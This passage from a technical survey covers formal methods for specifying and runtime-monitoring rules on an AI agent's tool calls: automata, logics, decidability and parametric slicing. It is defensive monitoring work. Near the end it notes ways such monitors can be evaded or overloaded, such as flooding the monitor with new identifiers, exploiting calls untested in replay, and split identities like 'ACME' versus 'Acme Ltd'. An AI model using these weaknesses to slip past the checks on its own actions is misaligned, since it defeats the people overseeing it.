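Under the nondeterministic reading, an automaton can guess which value will matter. Havlena and colleagues illustrate this with the traces in which some value occurs twice, and the same automaton can detect a payee who receives two payments. It skips payments until it guesses that the current payee will be paid again, then stores that payee and compares later payees with it. One register is enough because the automaton accepts a trace if any run guesses correctly. No deterministic or universal register automaton recognises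 these traces.

The rule that no payee may receive two payments needs the universal reading. Every payment starts a run that stores the payee and fails if a later payment has the same payee. This is the same automaton with its accepting and non-accepting states exchanged. In general, if an automaton has a transition for every possible call, exchanging these states and switching the reading produces an automaton that accepts exactly the traces the original rejects.

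Guessing cannot replace the universal reading here. *A pumping-like lemma for languages over infinite alphabets* (Danieli, 2025) shows that a nondeterministic register automaton that accepts arbitrarily long words also accepts words in which one block of values repeats any number of times in a row. A trace in which all payees differ contains no such repetition.

The standard example for the universal reading is "every request is later granted", with no limit on the number of clients. Khalimov, Maderbacher and Bloem (2018), in *Bounded Synthesis of Register Transducers*, draw an automaton for it with two states and one register. P6 has the same form, since the agent must unlock every locked record before the session ends. One run stays in a "watching" state throughout. Each call lock(r) starts another run, which stores r and stays in a "waiting" state until unlock(r) occurs. After lock(5)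 and lock(6), one run is watching, one is waiting for 5 and one is waiting for 6. If the agent unlocks record 5 and then ends the session, the run that holds 6 is still waiting, so the automaton rejects the trace.

A nondeterministic automaton cannot do this, because a single accepting run would have to track all the open requests, and k registers can hold only k of them. The universal automaton assigns each request its own run, but it only accepts or rejects traces. Computing a strategy that fulfils such a duty requires a register transducer, which also produces output.

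None of the three readings can express P2 as long as registers can hold only values that have already occurred. To catch pay(99, 50), a run must check that no earlier call approved 99, so it needs 99 in a register before that number first appears. *Automata theory in nominal sets* (Bojańczyk, Klin and Lasota, 2014) defines automata that allow this, because a run may begin in any of infinitely many initial states, each carrying a different value. Under the universal reading, such an automaton needs only one register for P2. For every possible payee x, one run starts with x in its register. It moves to a permanently safe state on approve(x) and fails if pay(x) comes first. A monitor can follow these infinitely many runs because the runs for all payees that have not yet occurred are in the same state, so a single entry can represent them.

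The table shows which readings can express each rule when registers hold only values that have already occurred.

| Rule | Deterministic | Nondeterministic | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Some payee receives two payments | no | yes | no |
| No payee receives two payments | no | no | yes |
| The agent later unlocks every locked record | no | no | yes |
| P2 | no | no | no |

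A program that follows a universal automaton has to track all of its runs, so even if each run has only one register, the program's memory can grow with every new payee or record.

### Classes of relations instead of classes of values

Register automata do not need a fixed grouping of payees, but they still have a finite quotient, based on patterns of equality. The P3 automaton tests only equality, so consistently renaming the payees never changes its verdict. Its next move depends only on its state and the equality type, which is the pattern of equalities among the registers and the current value. Khalimov and colleagues describe the idea of tracking equality types instead of values as folklore.

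For any fixed number of registers, the number of equality types is finite. Each type is one way of grouping the stored and current values by equality, so there are two types with one register ("equal" and "different"), five with two, and fifteen with three. The class of a payee now depends on the trace so far. With one register, payee 42 is in the class "different" while the register holds 17, and moves to "equal" once a lookup has returned 42 and the register stores it. The pigeonhole argument against P3 does not apply here, because it relies on classes staying fixed throughout the session.

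Bojańczyk and colleagues put this in more general terms by requiring finitely many orbits instead of finitely many states. Two configurations are in the same orbit if a permitted renaming turns one into the other. Their example is an automaton for three-letter words whose last value equals one of the first two. It has infinitely many states because it stores the values in the state itself, but it has only six orbits.

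The number of orbits depends on what the automaton stores and how it can compare values. Pairs of values form two orbits if it can test only equality, and three if it can also test which value is larger. Sets of values with no limit on their size form infinitely many orbits, because no renaming turns a set of three payees into a set of four. The set of approved payees in P2 therefore has no finite quotient even of this more flexible kind. If the automaton can compute the difference between two integers, even pairs form infinitely many orbits, one for each difference. P5 has this problem because it adds up payments and fees.

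Li and colleagues cite a theorem about rules that depend only on how the values in a trace compare with each other. Two traces are equivalent, roughly, if their memorable values match and the same continuations are acceptable after both. A deterministic register automaton for such a rule exists exactly when this equivalence has finitely many classes.

The finite structure also helps with testing and analysis. According to Khalimov and colleagues, Kaminski and Francez proved that if a nondeterministic automaton with k registers accepts some trace, it also accepts one with at most k + 1 different values. Two payee numbers are therefore enough to test the P3 automaton for reachable violations. Fujinami (2026) notes in *Efficient Nominal Automata Computation with Strong Nominal Sets* that specialised algorithms compare deterministic register automata in polynomial time by working one orbit at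 a time. General-purpose tools that leave the comparisons to an SMT solver hide the orbits and slow down quickly, even on small examples.

### Symbolic register automata

Symbolic finite automata cannot express P3, and plain register automata cannot express P1 because they cannot test the size of an amount. *Symbolic Register Automata* (D'Antoni, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018) combines the two models. Each transition carries a predicate φ and three sets of registers, E, I and U. The automaton can take the transition on a value a if a satisfies φ, equals the content of every register in E and differs from the content of every register in I. It then stores a in every register in U.

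A register comparison in this model covers the whole letter. If pay(17, 800) were a single letter, the automaton would compare the amount along with the payee. To avoid this, one can write each call as several letters, with the tool's name followed by its arguments. An automaton for P1 and P3 together then reads the example's calls as follows:

1. After the letter "lookup", it reads the returned payee and stores it in r.
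2. After "approve", it reads any value and stores nothing.
3. After "pay", it reads a payee that must equal r, and then an amount that must satisfy "at most 1,000".

A payment to the wrong payee or of too large an amount has no matching transition, so the automaton rejects the trace.

Combining predicates with registers makes analysis harder, because a stored value has to satisfy every predicate that the automaton applies to it. In one example from D'Antoni and colleagues, the first transition stores a non-zero multiple of 3, and the second requires the same value to be a multiple of 5 between 0 and 10. A solver finds that each predicate is satisfiable on its own, but no number satisfies both, so the automaton accepts nothing. To detect this, their algorithm records which minterm the stored value belongs to for each state and register. When a transition requires a value that is in no register,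 the algorithm also checks that enough values exist. If only two values satisfy the predicate and the registers already hold both, the automaton cannot take that transition.

The analysis therefore combines two finite quotients: minterms, which group values by the predicates they satisfy, and equality types, which record which values are equal. If the predicate language is decidable, the main decidability results for plain register automata still hold. D'Antoni and colleagues prove that emptiness is decidable, and that inclusion and equivalence are decidable for deterministic automata but not for nondeterministic ones. The intersection and union constructions work for any of these automata, but the complement construction requires a deterministic one.

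The experiments used 19 automata for regular expressions with backreferences, over an alphabet of 2¹⁶ characters. One group of expressions checked whether IP addresses agree in a given number of positions. The symbolic register automaton had 44 states in every case. An equivalent symbolic finite automaton must encode the stored digits in its states. It had 4,013 states for two positions, 39,113 for three and 372,113 for four, and for six it did not fit in memory.

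The time to check a text grew linearly with its length. The program processed tens of millions of characters in under ten seconds and was on average 50 times faster than Java's standard regular expression library, which ran out of stack space on some texts of 20,000 characters. Checking time is the relevant measure for monitoring, because the automaton only has to follow one trace.

Comparing and analysing automata scaled much worse. For expressions that check product codes, the emptiness test took 0.125 seconds with three registers, 1.3 seconds with four and 13.6 seconds with five, and with seven it exceeded the 300-second limit. Each register held one character, so a three-character code needed three registers. A tool call's identifier can be stored as one value in one register, however long it is, so a policy may need fewer registers than these expressions did.

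Registers in this model support only equality, so they cannot express a rule that compares values by size, such as one that a payment may not exceed the amount in the latest quote. D'Antoni and colleagues warn that most richer comparisons quickly lead to undecidability, and that register automata with arbitrary linear arithmetic can simulate a machine with two counters. Comparisons of order alone can be manageable. Li and colleagues treat deterministic automata over the rational numbers that can check, for example, whether a third value lies between the first two, and for which finding the smallest equivalent automaton remains decidable. Their results on ordered values assume that there is always another value between any two, which holds for rational numbers but not for amounts in whole cents.

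## Checking a policy for contradictions before using it

Suppose that a company already enforces P2, which allows pay(x) only after approve(x). Someone then adds a rule against mistyped account numbers: approve(x) may occur only after pay(x), so that the approver can first see a test payment arrive in the right account. Each rule is reasonable by itself. Together they forbid every payment and every approval, because for any payee, whichever of the two calls comes first breaks a rule. An agent that has only these two tools cannot make a single call:

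| Attempt | Call | P2 | New rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay(17, 1) | broken | holds | refused |
| 2 | approve(17) | holds | broken | refused |
| 3 | pay(42, 1) | broken | holds | refused |
| 4 | approve(42) | holds | broken | refused |

The shield is working correctly here. But each refusal reports a missing step that the other rule forbids, so the log makes the agent look confused, and the agent can keep trying new payees indefinitely. It is better to find such a contradiction before deployment, and an algorithm can do this for some kinds of rules.

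### From an author's questions to decision problems

Write L(P) for the set of traces that satisfy a policy P. The questions an author might ask before deployment are then questions about such sets:

- Can the agent keep all the rules at once? This asks whether L(P) contains any trace, which is satisfiability for a formula and emptiness for an automaton.
- Does rule R make rule S redundant? This is the inclusion L(R) ⊆ L(S).
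- Does the new version permit anything that the old one forbade? It does unless L(new) ⊆ L(old).
- Does a rule forbid anything at all? For an automaton, this is universality, the question of whether it accepts every trace.

A trace without any calls satisfies both rules in the example, so for the first question the author has to add a goal, such as "at least one payment occurs". The author should repeat the check with a goal for every tool the agent is supposed to use.

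In a logic with negation, a satisfiability algorithm is enough to answer all four questions. For instance, two versions can be compared by checking whether "new and not old" is satisfiable. Doing the same with automata requires a complement construction, which many automata over infinite alphabets lack.

A satisfiable policy may still be impossible to enforce. For example, P6 is satisfiable, but the environment may refuse the token. Enforcement depends on realizability, which Exibard and colleagues prove undecidable for both nondeterministic and universal register automata.

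### What register automata can answer

Demri and Lazić show in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* that emptiness of a nondeterministic register automaton is PSPACE-complete for finite and infinite traces. Their algorithm searches the finite graph of states and equality types for an accepting path. The problem is hard because two registers can hold values that stand for 0 and 1, and each further register can then hold one bit, so even a deterministic automaton can simulate a computer with limited memory. If the number of registers is fixed, the check takes polynomial time.

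Comparing two versions of a policy is no harder if the old version is deterministic, because the algorithm can then complement it, intersect the complement with the new version and test the result for emptiness. Suppose the old rule is P3 and a new version also accepts the payee from the lookup before the latest one. P3 needs one register and the new version two, so the combined automaton has three. The emptiness test then finds a trace such as this one:

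1. lookup returns 17
2. lookup returns 42
3. pay(17, 50)

This method fails for nondeterministic register automata. Neven, Schwentick and Vianu (2004) proved in *Finite state machines for strings over infinite alphabets* that universality is undecidable for them. Inclusion is therefore undecidable too, because an automaton is universal exactly when it includes one that accepts every trace. However, inclusion is decidable over finite traces if the containing automaton has only one register.

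Likewise, emptiness of universal register automata on finite traces is decidable with one register and undecidable with two. Combining several one-register rules still requires only one register, because each run of the combined automaton follows only one rule. An author can therefore check P3, "no payee receives two payments" and "the agent later unlocks every locked record" together. P2 cannot be checked this way because no universal register automaton of this kind can express it.

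An agent that runs indefinitely produces an infinite trace. Ciancia and Sammartino prove that emptiness and equivalence are decidable for a class of deterministic automata that read infinite traces over infinite alphabets. If two such automata differ, they differ on some trace made up of a finite beginning and a block that repeats forever, so there is always an example of the difference that can be written down finitely.

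### Data automata and logic with two variables

Bojańczyk, David and colleagues, in *Two-Variable Logic on Data Words*, define an automaton that can express P2. A data automaton has no registers and works in two stages:

1. A base automaton reads the labels of the trace without their values and writes a new label at every position. It may be nondeterministic.
2. For each data value, a class automaton reads the new labels at the positions that carry this value, in order.

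The data automaton accepts a trace if the base automaton has an accepting run whose output satisfies the class automaton for every value. For P2, the base automaton copies the labels, and the class automaton rejects any sequence in which "pay" appears without an earlier "approve". In the example trace from the beginning, the class automaton reads "lookup, approve, pay" for payee 17 and "approve, pay" for payee 42, and accepts both. For payee 99 it reads only "pay", which it rejects, so the data automaton rejects the trace.

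For the contradictory pair, the class automaton enforces both orders, so it accepts only sequences without payments or approvals. If the base automaton requires at least one payment, no trace satisfies both automata, and an emptiness test detects the contradiction.

To test emptiness, the algorithm ignores which payee is which and counts how many are in each state of the class automaton, for example how many have an approval but no payment. The result is a finite automaton with counters that can go up and down but not below zero. It cannot check whether a counter is zero during a run, although all counters must be zero at the end. Emptiness of these multicounter automata is decidable, but testing it takes at least exponential memory in the worst case.

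Data automata can also simulate every register automaton, so P3 can be expressed as a data automaton too. Data automata have no general complement construction, so they can only be used to check satisfiability.

Bojańczyk and colleagues use data automata to decide a logic that does have negation. Its formulas use only two variables, x and y, which range over positions in the trace, and a formula may reuse them. It can compare positions by order, test whether one directly follows another, and write x ~ y if two positions carry the same value. P2 becomes:

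∀x (pay(x) → ∃y (y < x ∧ approve(y) ∧ x ~ y))

P3 is harder to write this way, because "the latest lookup" involves three positions: the payment, the lookup and any other lookup between them. With a third variable, satisfiability becomes undecidable. A stricter version of P3, in which every payment must directly follow its lookup, needs only two:

∀x (pay(x) → ∃y (x = y + 1 ∧ lookup(y) ∧ x ~ y))

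Satisfiability for the two-variable logic is at least as hard as emptiness of multicounter automata. Rules like P2 that use the order of positions but not direct succession are much easier to check, taking nondeterministic exponential time. The logic with direct succession but not the order also has an elementary bound. David, Libkin and Tan give a much simpler decidability proof for two-variable logics on data words in *On the Satisfiability of Two-Variable Logic over Data Words*.

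Tool calls often have more than one argument, but an argument that the rules only test against a limit can go into the labels. For example, one label can cover payments up to 1,000 and another larger payments, so P1 and P2 fit together in the logic. P4, however, concerns both a document and an address, and each may have to match values in earlier calls. With two values per position, satisfiability is undecidable even for formulas with only two variables. It is also undecidable if formulas can test which of two values is larger.

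### The freeze quantifier

Temporal logic can compare values across positions with the freeze quantifier, written ↓. The formula ↓₁φ stores the current value in register 1 and continues with φ, and inside φ the symbol ↑₁ is true wherever the current value equals the stored one. With U for "until", F for "eventually" and X for "next", P3 becomes:

¬(¬lookup U pay) ∧ ¬F(lookup ∧ ↓₁X(¬lookup U (pay ∧ ¬↑₁)))

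The first half rules out a payment before any lookup. The second half rules out a lookup whose payee goes into the register, followed by a payment to someone else before the next lookup. P2 is shorter, but it uses the operator F⁻¹, which means "at some earlier position or now":

G(pay → ↓₁F⁻¹(approve ∧ ↑₁))

The operator F⁻¹ affects whether satisfiability is decidable, even though the two rules look similar. Demri and Lazić prove that satisfiability on finite traces is decidable for formulas with one register and only future operators. The problem is not primitive recursive, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the worst-case running time. Adding F⁻¹ or a second register makes the problem undecidable. According to *Alternating register automata on finite words and trees* (2012), adding a quantifier over all values that occur from the current position onwards also makes it undecidable,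 although this quantifier would express P2 without looking back.

### How rules about payees can encode a computation

No algorithm can check every policy for contradictions, even if the rules only test whether two payees are the same, because such rules can encode counters in a trace. The proof, like the one for extended symbolic automata, relies on programs with two unbounded counters, which they can increment, decrement and test for zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a program halts. Demri and Lazić encode these programs in data words, and their encoding translates directly into tool calls.

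Let one counter be the number of payees who have an approval but no payment yet. A call approve(x) adds 1, pay(x) subtracts 1, and a third tool, audit, tests for zero. Four rules make the calls behave like a counter:

- No payee receives two approvals.
- No payee receives two payments.
- A payment to x requires an earlier approval of x, which is P2.
- An audit may occur only if every payee approved so far has received a payment.

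The first three rules match each payment with its own earlier approval, so the counter never falls below zero. After approve(17), approve(42) and pay(17, 50), the counter is 1, and the fourth rule forbids an audit. After pay(42, 50), the counter is 0, and an audit is possible. A second set of three tools provides the other counter.

One more rule requires the calls to follow the program's instructions from the start to the halting instruction. This rule depends only on the tools' names, and a finite automaton can express it. A trace that satisfies all the rules is then a complete record of a halting run, with a new payee for every addition. Such a trace exists exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that always decided satisfiability would also decide halting, which is impossible. The argument requires an unlimited supply of payees, because with only 500, no counter could pass 500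 and a finite search would settle the question.

The encoding also explains why the decidable logics cannot express all the rules. If P2 is missing, a trace may contain payments to unapproved payees. These count as subtractions that leave the counter unchanged, so a counter may be higher than it should be. Demri and Lazić show that halting is decidable for programs with this kind of error. One-register formulas with future operators can express the other rules, so they cannot also express P2, because their satisfiability problem would then be undecidable. Two-variable logic can express P2 and the two rules against repetition, but not the audit rule, which relates an approval, a payment and the audit between or after them. Without the audit rule, the program cannot test for zero and becomes a multicounter automaton.

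A particular policy with such rules can still be easy to check. For example, a two-line proof by hand shows that P2 contradicts the test-payment rule.

### Quantifiers and arithmetic

First-order temporal logic allows quantifiers over data values anywhere in a formula, and with F⁻¹ it expresses P2 as G ∀x (pay(x) → F⁻¹approve(x)). Its satisfiability problem is undecidable because it contains ordinary first-order logic, where satisfiability is already undecidable. The monodic fragment of the temporal logic allows at most one free variable in any subformula that begins with a temporal operator, and is decidable if the part without temporal operators also comes from a suitable decidable class. P2 is monodic, but P4 as naturally written is not, because "this owner earlier consented to this address" has two free variables.

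LTL modulo theories, as used so far, tests the values of one step at a time. Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023), in *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*, study a version for finite traces in which a formula can also compare a variable with its value at the next step. If r holds the latest lookup's payee and ○r is its value at the next step, P3 becomes:

G((lookup → ○r = payee) ∧ (¬lookup → ○r = r) ∧ (pay → payee = r))

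Here r starts at 0, which is not any payee's number, and a comparison with ○r counts as true at the last call. P2 would need a variable for the whole set of approved payees, and therefore a theory of arrays or sets.

Satisfiability in this logic is undecidable in general. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) describes a procedure that extends candidate traces one step at a time and uses an SMT solver to check whether the constraints collected so far can hold together. If the solver can decide the underlying theory, the procedure eventually finds a satisfying trace whenever one exists, but it may never stop if none exists. Geatti and colleagues give an example in which x starts below 0 and never rises, y starts at 1 and rises at every step, and the formula requires x and y to become equal. No finite number of steps produces a contradiction, so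 the basic search keeps postponing the equality and never stops.

Their remedy is to summarise what the steps so far imply about the current values. In the example, the summary after every step is "x is negative and y is greater than 1". Once a summary repeats with the same remaining obligations, a longer trace of this kind cannot achieve anything that a shorter one could not, and the search abandons it. The search always stops if a formula can produce only finitely many different summaries. Geatti and colleagues prove this for five kinds of formula:

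- Formulas without comparisons between steps, such as P1.
- Formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "next", such as "at some point, two consecutive payments go to the same payee".
- Formulas with bounded lookback, in which chains of dependent values have a maximum length once equal values count as one. P3 belongs here, because only equalities connect its steps.
- Formulas over the rational numbers whose repeated conditions only compare variables with each other or with constants, such as "no payment is larger than the previous one".
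- Formulas over the integers whose repeated conditions concern remainders, such as "each invoice number has the same remainder as the last when divided by 3".

P5 fits none of these descriptions because it adds an amount and a fee to the previous total at every payment. An algorithm can check whether a formula has bounded lookback for a given maximum, but whether any maximum exists is undecidable.

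The table collects the results for the main formalisms. "Future" means that formulas have no past operators.

| Formalism | Question | Finite traces | Infinite traces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic register automata | emptiness | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Demri and Lazić |
| Nondeterministic register automata | universality, inclusion | undecidable | undecidable | Neven and colleagues; Demri and Lazić |
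| Deterministic register automata | inclusion | in PSPACE | in PSPACE | Demri and Lazić |
| Data automata | emptiness | decidable | decidable | Bojańczyk and colleagues |
| Two-variable logic | satisfiability | decidable | decidable | Bojańczyk and colleagues |
| Freeze LTL, one register, future | satisfiability | decidable, not primitive recursive | undecidable | Demri and Lazić |
| Freeze LTL, two registers or F⁻¹ | satisfiability | undecidable | undecidable | Demri and Lazić |
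| LTL modulo theories, finite traces | satisfiability | undecidable in general, decidable for five fragments | not applicable | Geatti and colleagues |

In some of the undecidable cases, a partial check is still possible. For freeze formulas on finite traces, a search eventually finds a satisfying trace if one exists. For one register and future operators on infinite traces, a procedure can eventually confirm every contradiction but may run forever on a consistent policy. With two registers or F⁻¹ on infinite traces, no procedure can confirm every contradiction, and none can confirm every consistent policy.

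### When no algorithm decides the question

An author whose rules fall into an undecidable class can change the rules, search for traces of limited length, or test.

Changing a rule often has little downside. If at most three approvals can be valid at a time, P2 fits into three registers, and a deterministic automaton can then answer every question in this section. The answers apply to the changed rule, so the policy author should deploy that version. If the original stays in force, only some conclusions carry over. A stricter rule permits fewer traces, so any trace found for it also satisfies the original, but a contradiction may come from the added strictness alone. A looser rule permits more traces, so if it is contradictory, the original is too, but a trace found for it may violate the original.

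To search for traces of up to n calls, a program creates variables for the tool and arguments of each call, writes the rules as constraints on them and uses an SMT solver to look for values that satisfy the constraints. It starts with n = 1 and increases n until the solver finds a trace or time runs out. To compare two versions of a policy, it adds the constraint that the old version forbids the trace. Any trace the solver finds is conclusive. If the solver proves that none exists up to length 20, traces of 21 calls remain unchecked, as does any length for which it returns "unknown". For the contradictory pair with the goal of one payment, this search would rule out one length after another without ever proving that no trace exists at any length.

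Sometimes a known maximum length makes the search complete. If the finite graph of a register automaton has an accepting path, it has one that visits no node twice, so searching up to the number of nodes is enough. For an undecidable class, no algorithm can compute such a maximum from the rules, because searching up to it would decide the question.

Testing needs neither a solver nor a formal translation of the rules. The author writes at least one ordinary session for each tool and runs it through the monitor. If the monitor accepts a session in which the agent approves and pays a supplier, that session proves the rules permit a payment. Under P2 and the test-payment rule, the monitor would reject every such session, and the rejections should prompt someone to review the policy. A rejected test does not prove a contradiction, since a different session might have passed. When changing an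 existing policy, the author can replay recorded sessions under both versions and examine every difference. Replay does not test calls that are missing from the recordings, and an attacker may choose those calls.

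## Monitoring with one monitor for each argument value

Before deployment, an author asks about every possible trace. A monitor follows only one finite trace, and every argument has a known value by the time the monitor reads it, so the monitor compares values instead of searching for them. For example, no algorithm can decide in general whether rules that turn approvals and payments into a counter permit a complete trace, but a program can check a given trace against them with little more than a list of approved payees and a list of paid ones.

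*Parametric Trace Slicing and Monitoring* (Chen and Roşu, 2009) introduced parametric slicing, a general method for monitoring each argument value separately. The rule's author writes it as if there were only one payee. The monitor then splits the trace into one sub-trace for each payee and runs a separate copy of the rule's automaton on each sub-trace.

### Bindings and slices

Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, give the full definitions and proofs. A parametric event is an event name with values for some, all or none of the rule's parameters. A binding is an assignment of values to parameters, such as {x = 17}. Two bindings are compatible if they agree on every parameter that both of them assign. The slice for a binding θ, written τ↾θ, keeps the names of the events in trace τ whose own binding is contained in θ:

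- ε↾θ = ε, where ε is the empty trace.
- (τ e⟨θ′⟩)↾θ = (τ↾θ) e if θ′ is contained in θ, and τ↾θ otherwise.

An event without parameters, such as the end of a session, therefore belongs to every slice.

P2 has one parameter, the payee x, and two relevant events, approve(x) and pay(x). The monitor ignores lookups and amounts. The automaton for a single payee starts in the state "unapproved". An approval moves it to "approved", where it stays, and a payment while it is still "unapproved" moves it to "broken". On the example trace, this gives three slices:

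| Payee | Calls in the slice | Slice | Final state | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 and 4 | approve, pay | approved | holds |
| 42 | 3 and 5 | approve, pay | approved | holds |
| 99 | 6 | pay | broken | broken |

Slicing produces a verdict for each binding. P2 as a whole is broken as soon as one payee's automaton reaches "broken", which happens here at the sixth call.

Slicing handles P2 with a three-state automaton that has no registers, whereas no fixed number of registers is enough for a deterministic automaton to handle it. The payees' numbers are stored in a table outside the automaton, and this table grows with every newly approved payee. Roşu and Chen note that no monitor can avoid this growth for a rule of this form without more information about the program it monitors. Slicing also needs no finite quotient of the payees, since each payee can have its own entry in the table.

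### Creating and updating monitors

The online algorithm never stores the slices themselves. Its table gives the current automaton state for each known binding, and at the start it contains only the empty binding, in the initial state. When an event e with binding θ arrives, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. If θ is already in the table, it skips to step 4.
2. It adds θ and copies the state of the largest binding that was already in the table and is contained in θ.
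3. It combines θ with every compatible binding in the table and adds any new combinations, choosing the state to copy in the same way.
4. It advances the automata for θ and for every binding that contains θ by one step on e, and reports any violations.

By copying a state, the algorithm avoids rereading the trace, because the copied automaton has already processed every earlier event that belongs to the new slice. For P2, when approve(17) occurs, the algorithm adds an entry for payee 17, copies the state "unapproved" from the empty binding and moves it to "approved". The later payment to 17 requires only step 4.

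Step 3 matters for rules with several parameters. Suppose that export(d, a) may occur only after clear(d), which marks document d as safe to share, and verify(a), which checks address a. The individual calls bind one parameter or both:

| Call | New binding | State copied from | State after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear(5) | {d = 5} | empty binding | cleared |
| verify(ann) | {a = ann} | empty binding | verified |
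| | {d = 5, a = ann} | {d = 5} | ready |
| export(5, ann) | none | | ready |
| export(5, bob) | {d = 5, a = bob} | {d = 5} | broken |

The partial binding {d = 5} can never break the rule by itself, because its slice contains no exports. The algorithm must still keep it, because a monitor for a new pair, such as document 5 and Bob, must start with the information that someone has cleared the document. JavaMOP, a tool that generates monitors for Java programs, originally required the first event in each slice to bind all parameters, so it could not monitor rules like this one. The algorithm above removed that restriction.

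Combinations can make the table very large. With 1,000 cleared documents and 1,000 verified addresses, the algorithm creates a million pairs, even if the agent exports almost nothing. This rule splits into two rules with one parameter each, "export a document only after clearing it" and "export to an address only after verifying it", which need only about 2,000 entries. The rule "export(d, a) only after consent(d, a)" cannot be split, but each consent already binds both parameters, so the table contains only pairs that actually occur.

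### Indexing and removing monitors

A monitor should not have to search its whole table at every call, and it can avoid this with an index that maps the values in an event to the entries the event affects. *MARQ* (Reger, Cuenca Cruz and Rydeheard, 2015) reports the effect of indexing in the tool MarQ on a trace of a million events about 5,000 resources. Monitoring took 96 seconds without an index and 0.2 seconds with an index on the resource. Removing support for features that the rule did not use reduced this to 0.1 seconds.

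The monitoring tool must also delete entries from the table, because most monitored objects in Java exist only briefly. One program in Roşu and Chen's experiments created 941,466 iterators, which are objects that step through the elements of a collection, but never had more than 19,605 at once. JavaMOP deletes an entry when Java has discarded every object in its binding. RV, its commercial successor, also works out which future events could still break the rule. For example, one tested rule forbids changing a collection while an iterator is stepping through it. Only another use of the iterator can complete a violation, so RV can delete the entry once Java has discarded the iterator, even if the collection still exists.

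This method does not work for an agent's identifiers, which are numbers and text that the agent can repeat at any time. The monitor has to determine from the rule when an entry is no longer needed. For a rule with one parameter, it can safely delete an entry that has returned to the initial state, since a new entry would behave the same. Under P6, unlocking a record returns its automaton to the initial state, so only the currently locked records need entries. Under P2, an approved payee's automaton never returns to the initial state. Deleting the entry for payee 17 after its approval would be unsafe, even though its automaton can no longer reach "broken", because the next payment to 17 would create a new entry in the state "unapproved" and count as a violation.

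### Measured overheads

Roşu and Chen tested five rules about collections and iterators on a set of Java benchmark programs. JavaMOP added less than 80% to the running time of most programs, but far more for three that used iterators heavily. For the worst of these, called bloat, the rule against changing a collection during iteration gave the following results:

| System | Added running time | Peak memory |
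|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 4.9 MB |
| Tracematches | 19,194% | 7.7 MB |
| JavaMOP | 569% | 146.8 MB |
| RV | 251% | 79.0 MB |

Tracematches, an earlier monitoring tool based on regular expressions, used little memory but made the program about 190 times slower. RV was faster than JavaMOP and used less memory, partly because it removed entries earlier.

Reger and colleagues report a later comparison from a 2014 competition for monitoring tools. In the track for running Java programs, MarQ scored 396.51 points and JavaMOP 396.45, which they interpret as a tie. JavaMOP was slightly faster and MarQ used slightly less memory. They also compared tools on recorded logs, including MonPoly, a tool that monitors a richer logic with quantifiers and time limits (MFOTL). On a log of 10 million events about requesting and releasing resources, MarQ took 2 seconds and MonPoly almost an hour. But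 MonPoly was faster at checking a limit on withdrawals, taking 1.5 seconds to MarQ's 2.6.

These programs produced millions of events within seconds, while an agent may make only a few tool calls a minute. MarQ's best time on the million-event trace is about a tenth of a microsecond per event, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a payment service takes. For agents, the size of the table is therefore a bigger concern than the speed of a typical update. gitmoss.fyi's *QEA* (2025), a software directory entry, lists MarQ's code as unmaintained and last updated in 2019. More recent work on runtime verification for Python, a common language for agent software, includes *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025).

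### Quantified event automata

Slicing keeps each payee's events together but loses their order relative to events about other payees. Consider P3, which allows payments only to the payee from the latest lookup, and these two traces:

- lookup returns 42, lookup returns 17, pay(17, 50)
- lookup returns 17, lookup returns 42, pay(17, 50)

The first trace satisfies P3 and the second violates it, but in both the slice for 17 is "lookup, pay" and the slice for 42 is "lookup", so plain slicing cannot distinguish them. One remedy is to record each lookup as two events, one without parameters and one with the returned payee. The event without parameters belongs to every slice, so the automaton for 17 can detect that another lookup has replaced its own. However, every lookup then updates every entry in the table.

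Barringer, Falcone and colleagues (2012), in *Quantified Event Automata*, extend the method itself. They give three examples of rules that plain slicing cannot express:

- No two philosophers may talk at the same time. The automaton must distinguish start(x) from start(y), but plain slicing requires a single list of variables for each event name.
- Bids for an item must keep rising. The item stays fixed within a slice, but the amount has to change.
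- Every voter belongs to some party and ranks all of that party's candidates. Plain slicing has no way to require that a suitable party exists.

A quantified event automaton has quantified variables and free variables. Quantified variables, marked "for all" or "there exists", create one instance of the automaton for each combination of values, as in slicing. Free variables work like registers within an instance and can be tested and overwritten. P3 needs one free variable for the latest payee and no quantifiers. A limit of 5,000 on the total paid to each payee needs "for all payees" and a free variable for the running total. JavaMOP can also keep such totals, but whoever writes the rule has to attach program code that computes them.

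P4 needs "there exists" because any one of a document's owners may consent. But the quantifiers stand in front of the whole automaton, so if the rule begins "for every document d and address a, there exists an owner", a single owner must justify every export of d to a during the session. Suppose Ann consents on Monday and Bob on Friday, and the agent exports d to a shortly after each consent. P4 permits both exports, but the automaton rejects the trace because neither owner's consent covers both. Adding "for every export time" before "there exists" fixes this but creates more instances.

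Mixing the two quantifiers also weakens the verdicts. When every quantifier is "for all", a violation is permanent once one instance can no longer succeed. With a mixture, the method of Barringer and colleagues gives only provisional verdicts. A shield that blocks calls only for permanent violations would never block anything under such a rule, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which provisional violations should stop a call.

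The number of instances can reach the product of the numbers of values for each quantified variable, so it helps to write rules with as few of these variables as possible. Reger and colleagues tried this with a rule that an object's hash code (a number computed from its contents) must not change while any container holds the object. Their first version quantified over both objects and containers. The second quantified only over objects and used a free variable to count the containers, which reduced the monitoring time on a trace of four million events from 12.3 seconds to 0.9.

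### Growing tables and split identities

In a long session, entries can accumulate until the monitor slows down or runs out of memory. A warning sign is an entry count that keeps rising with the number of calls while the number of open cases, such as locked records, stays level. An attacker can cause this buildup by getting the agent to mention thousands of new identifiers.

Under P2, a shield can limit the table's growth by not storing payees whose payments it has refused. After the refusal of pay(99, 50), payee 99 is still unapproved, so it needs no entry. Then only approvals add entries, and the company can limit those or let them expire. If the table still fills up, deleting entries has the same risks as a fixed buffer of recent values. Losing the table in a restart also has these risks, so a long-running monitor should save it to disk.

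Split identities are harder to notice. The definition of compatible bindings uses plain equality, so "ACME" and "Acme Ltd" are different payees to the monitor even if they are the same company. The consequences depend on the rule:

| Calls | Rule | Verdict | Correct for one company |
|---|---|---|---|
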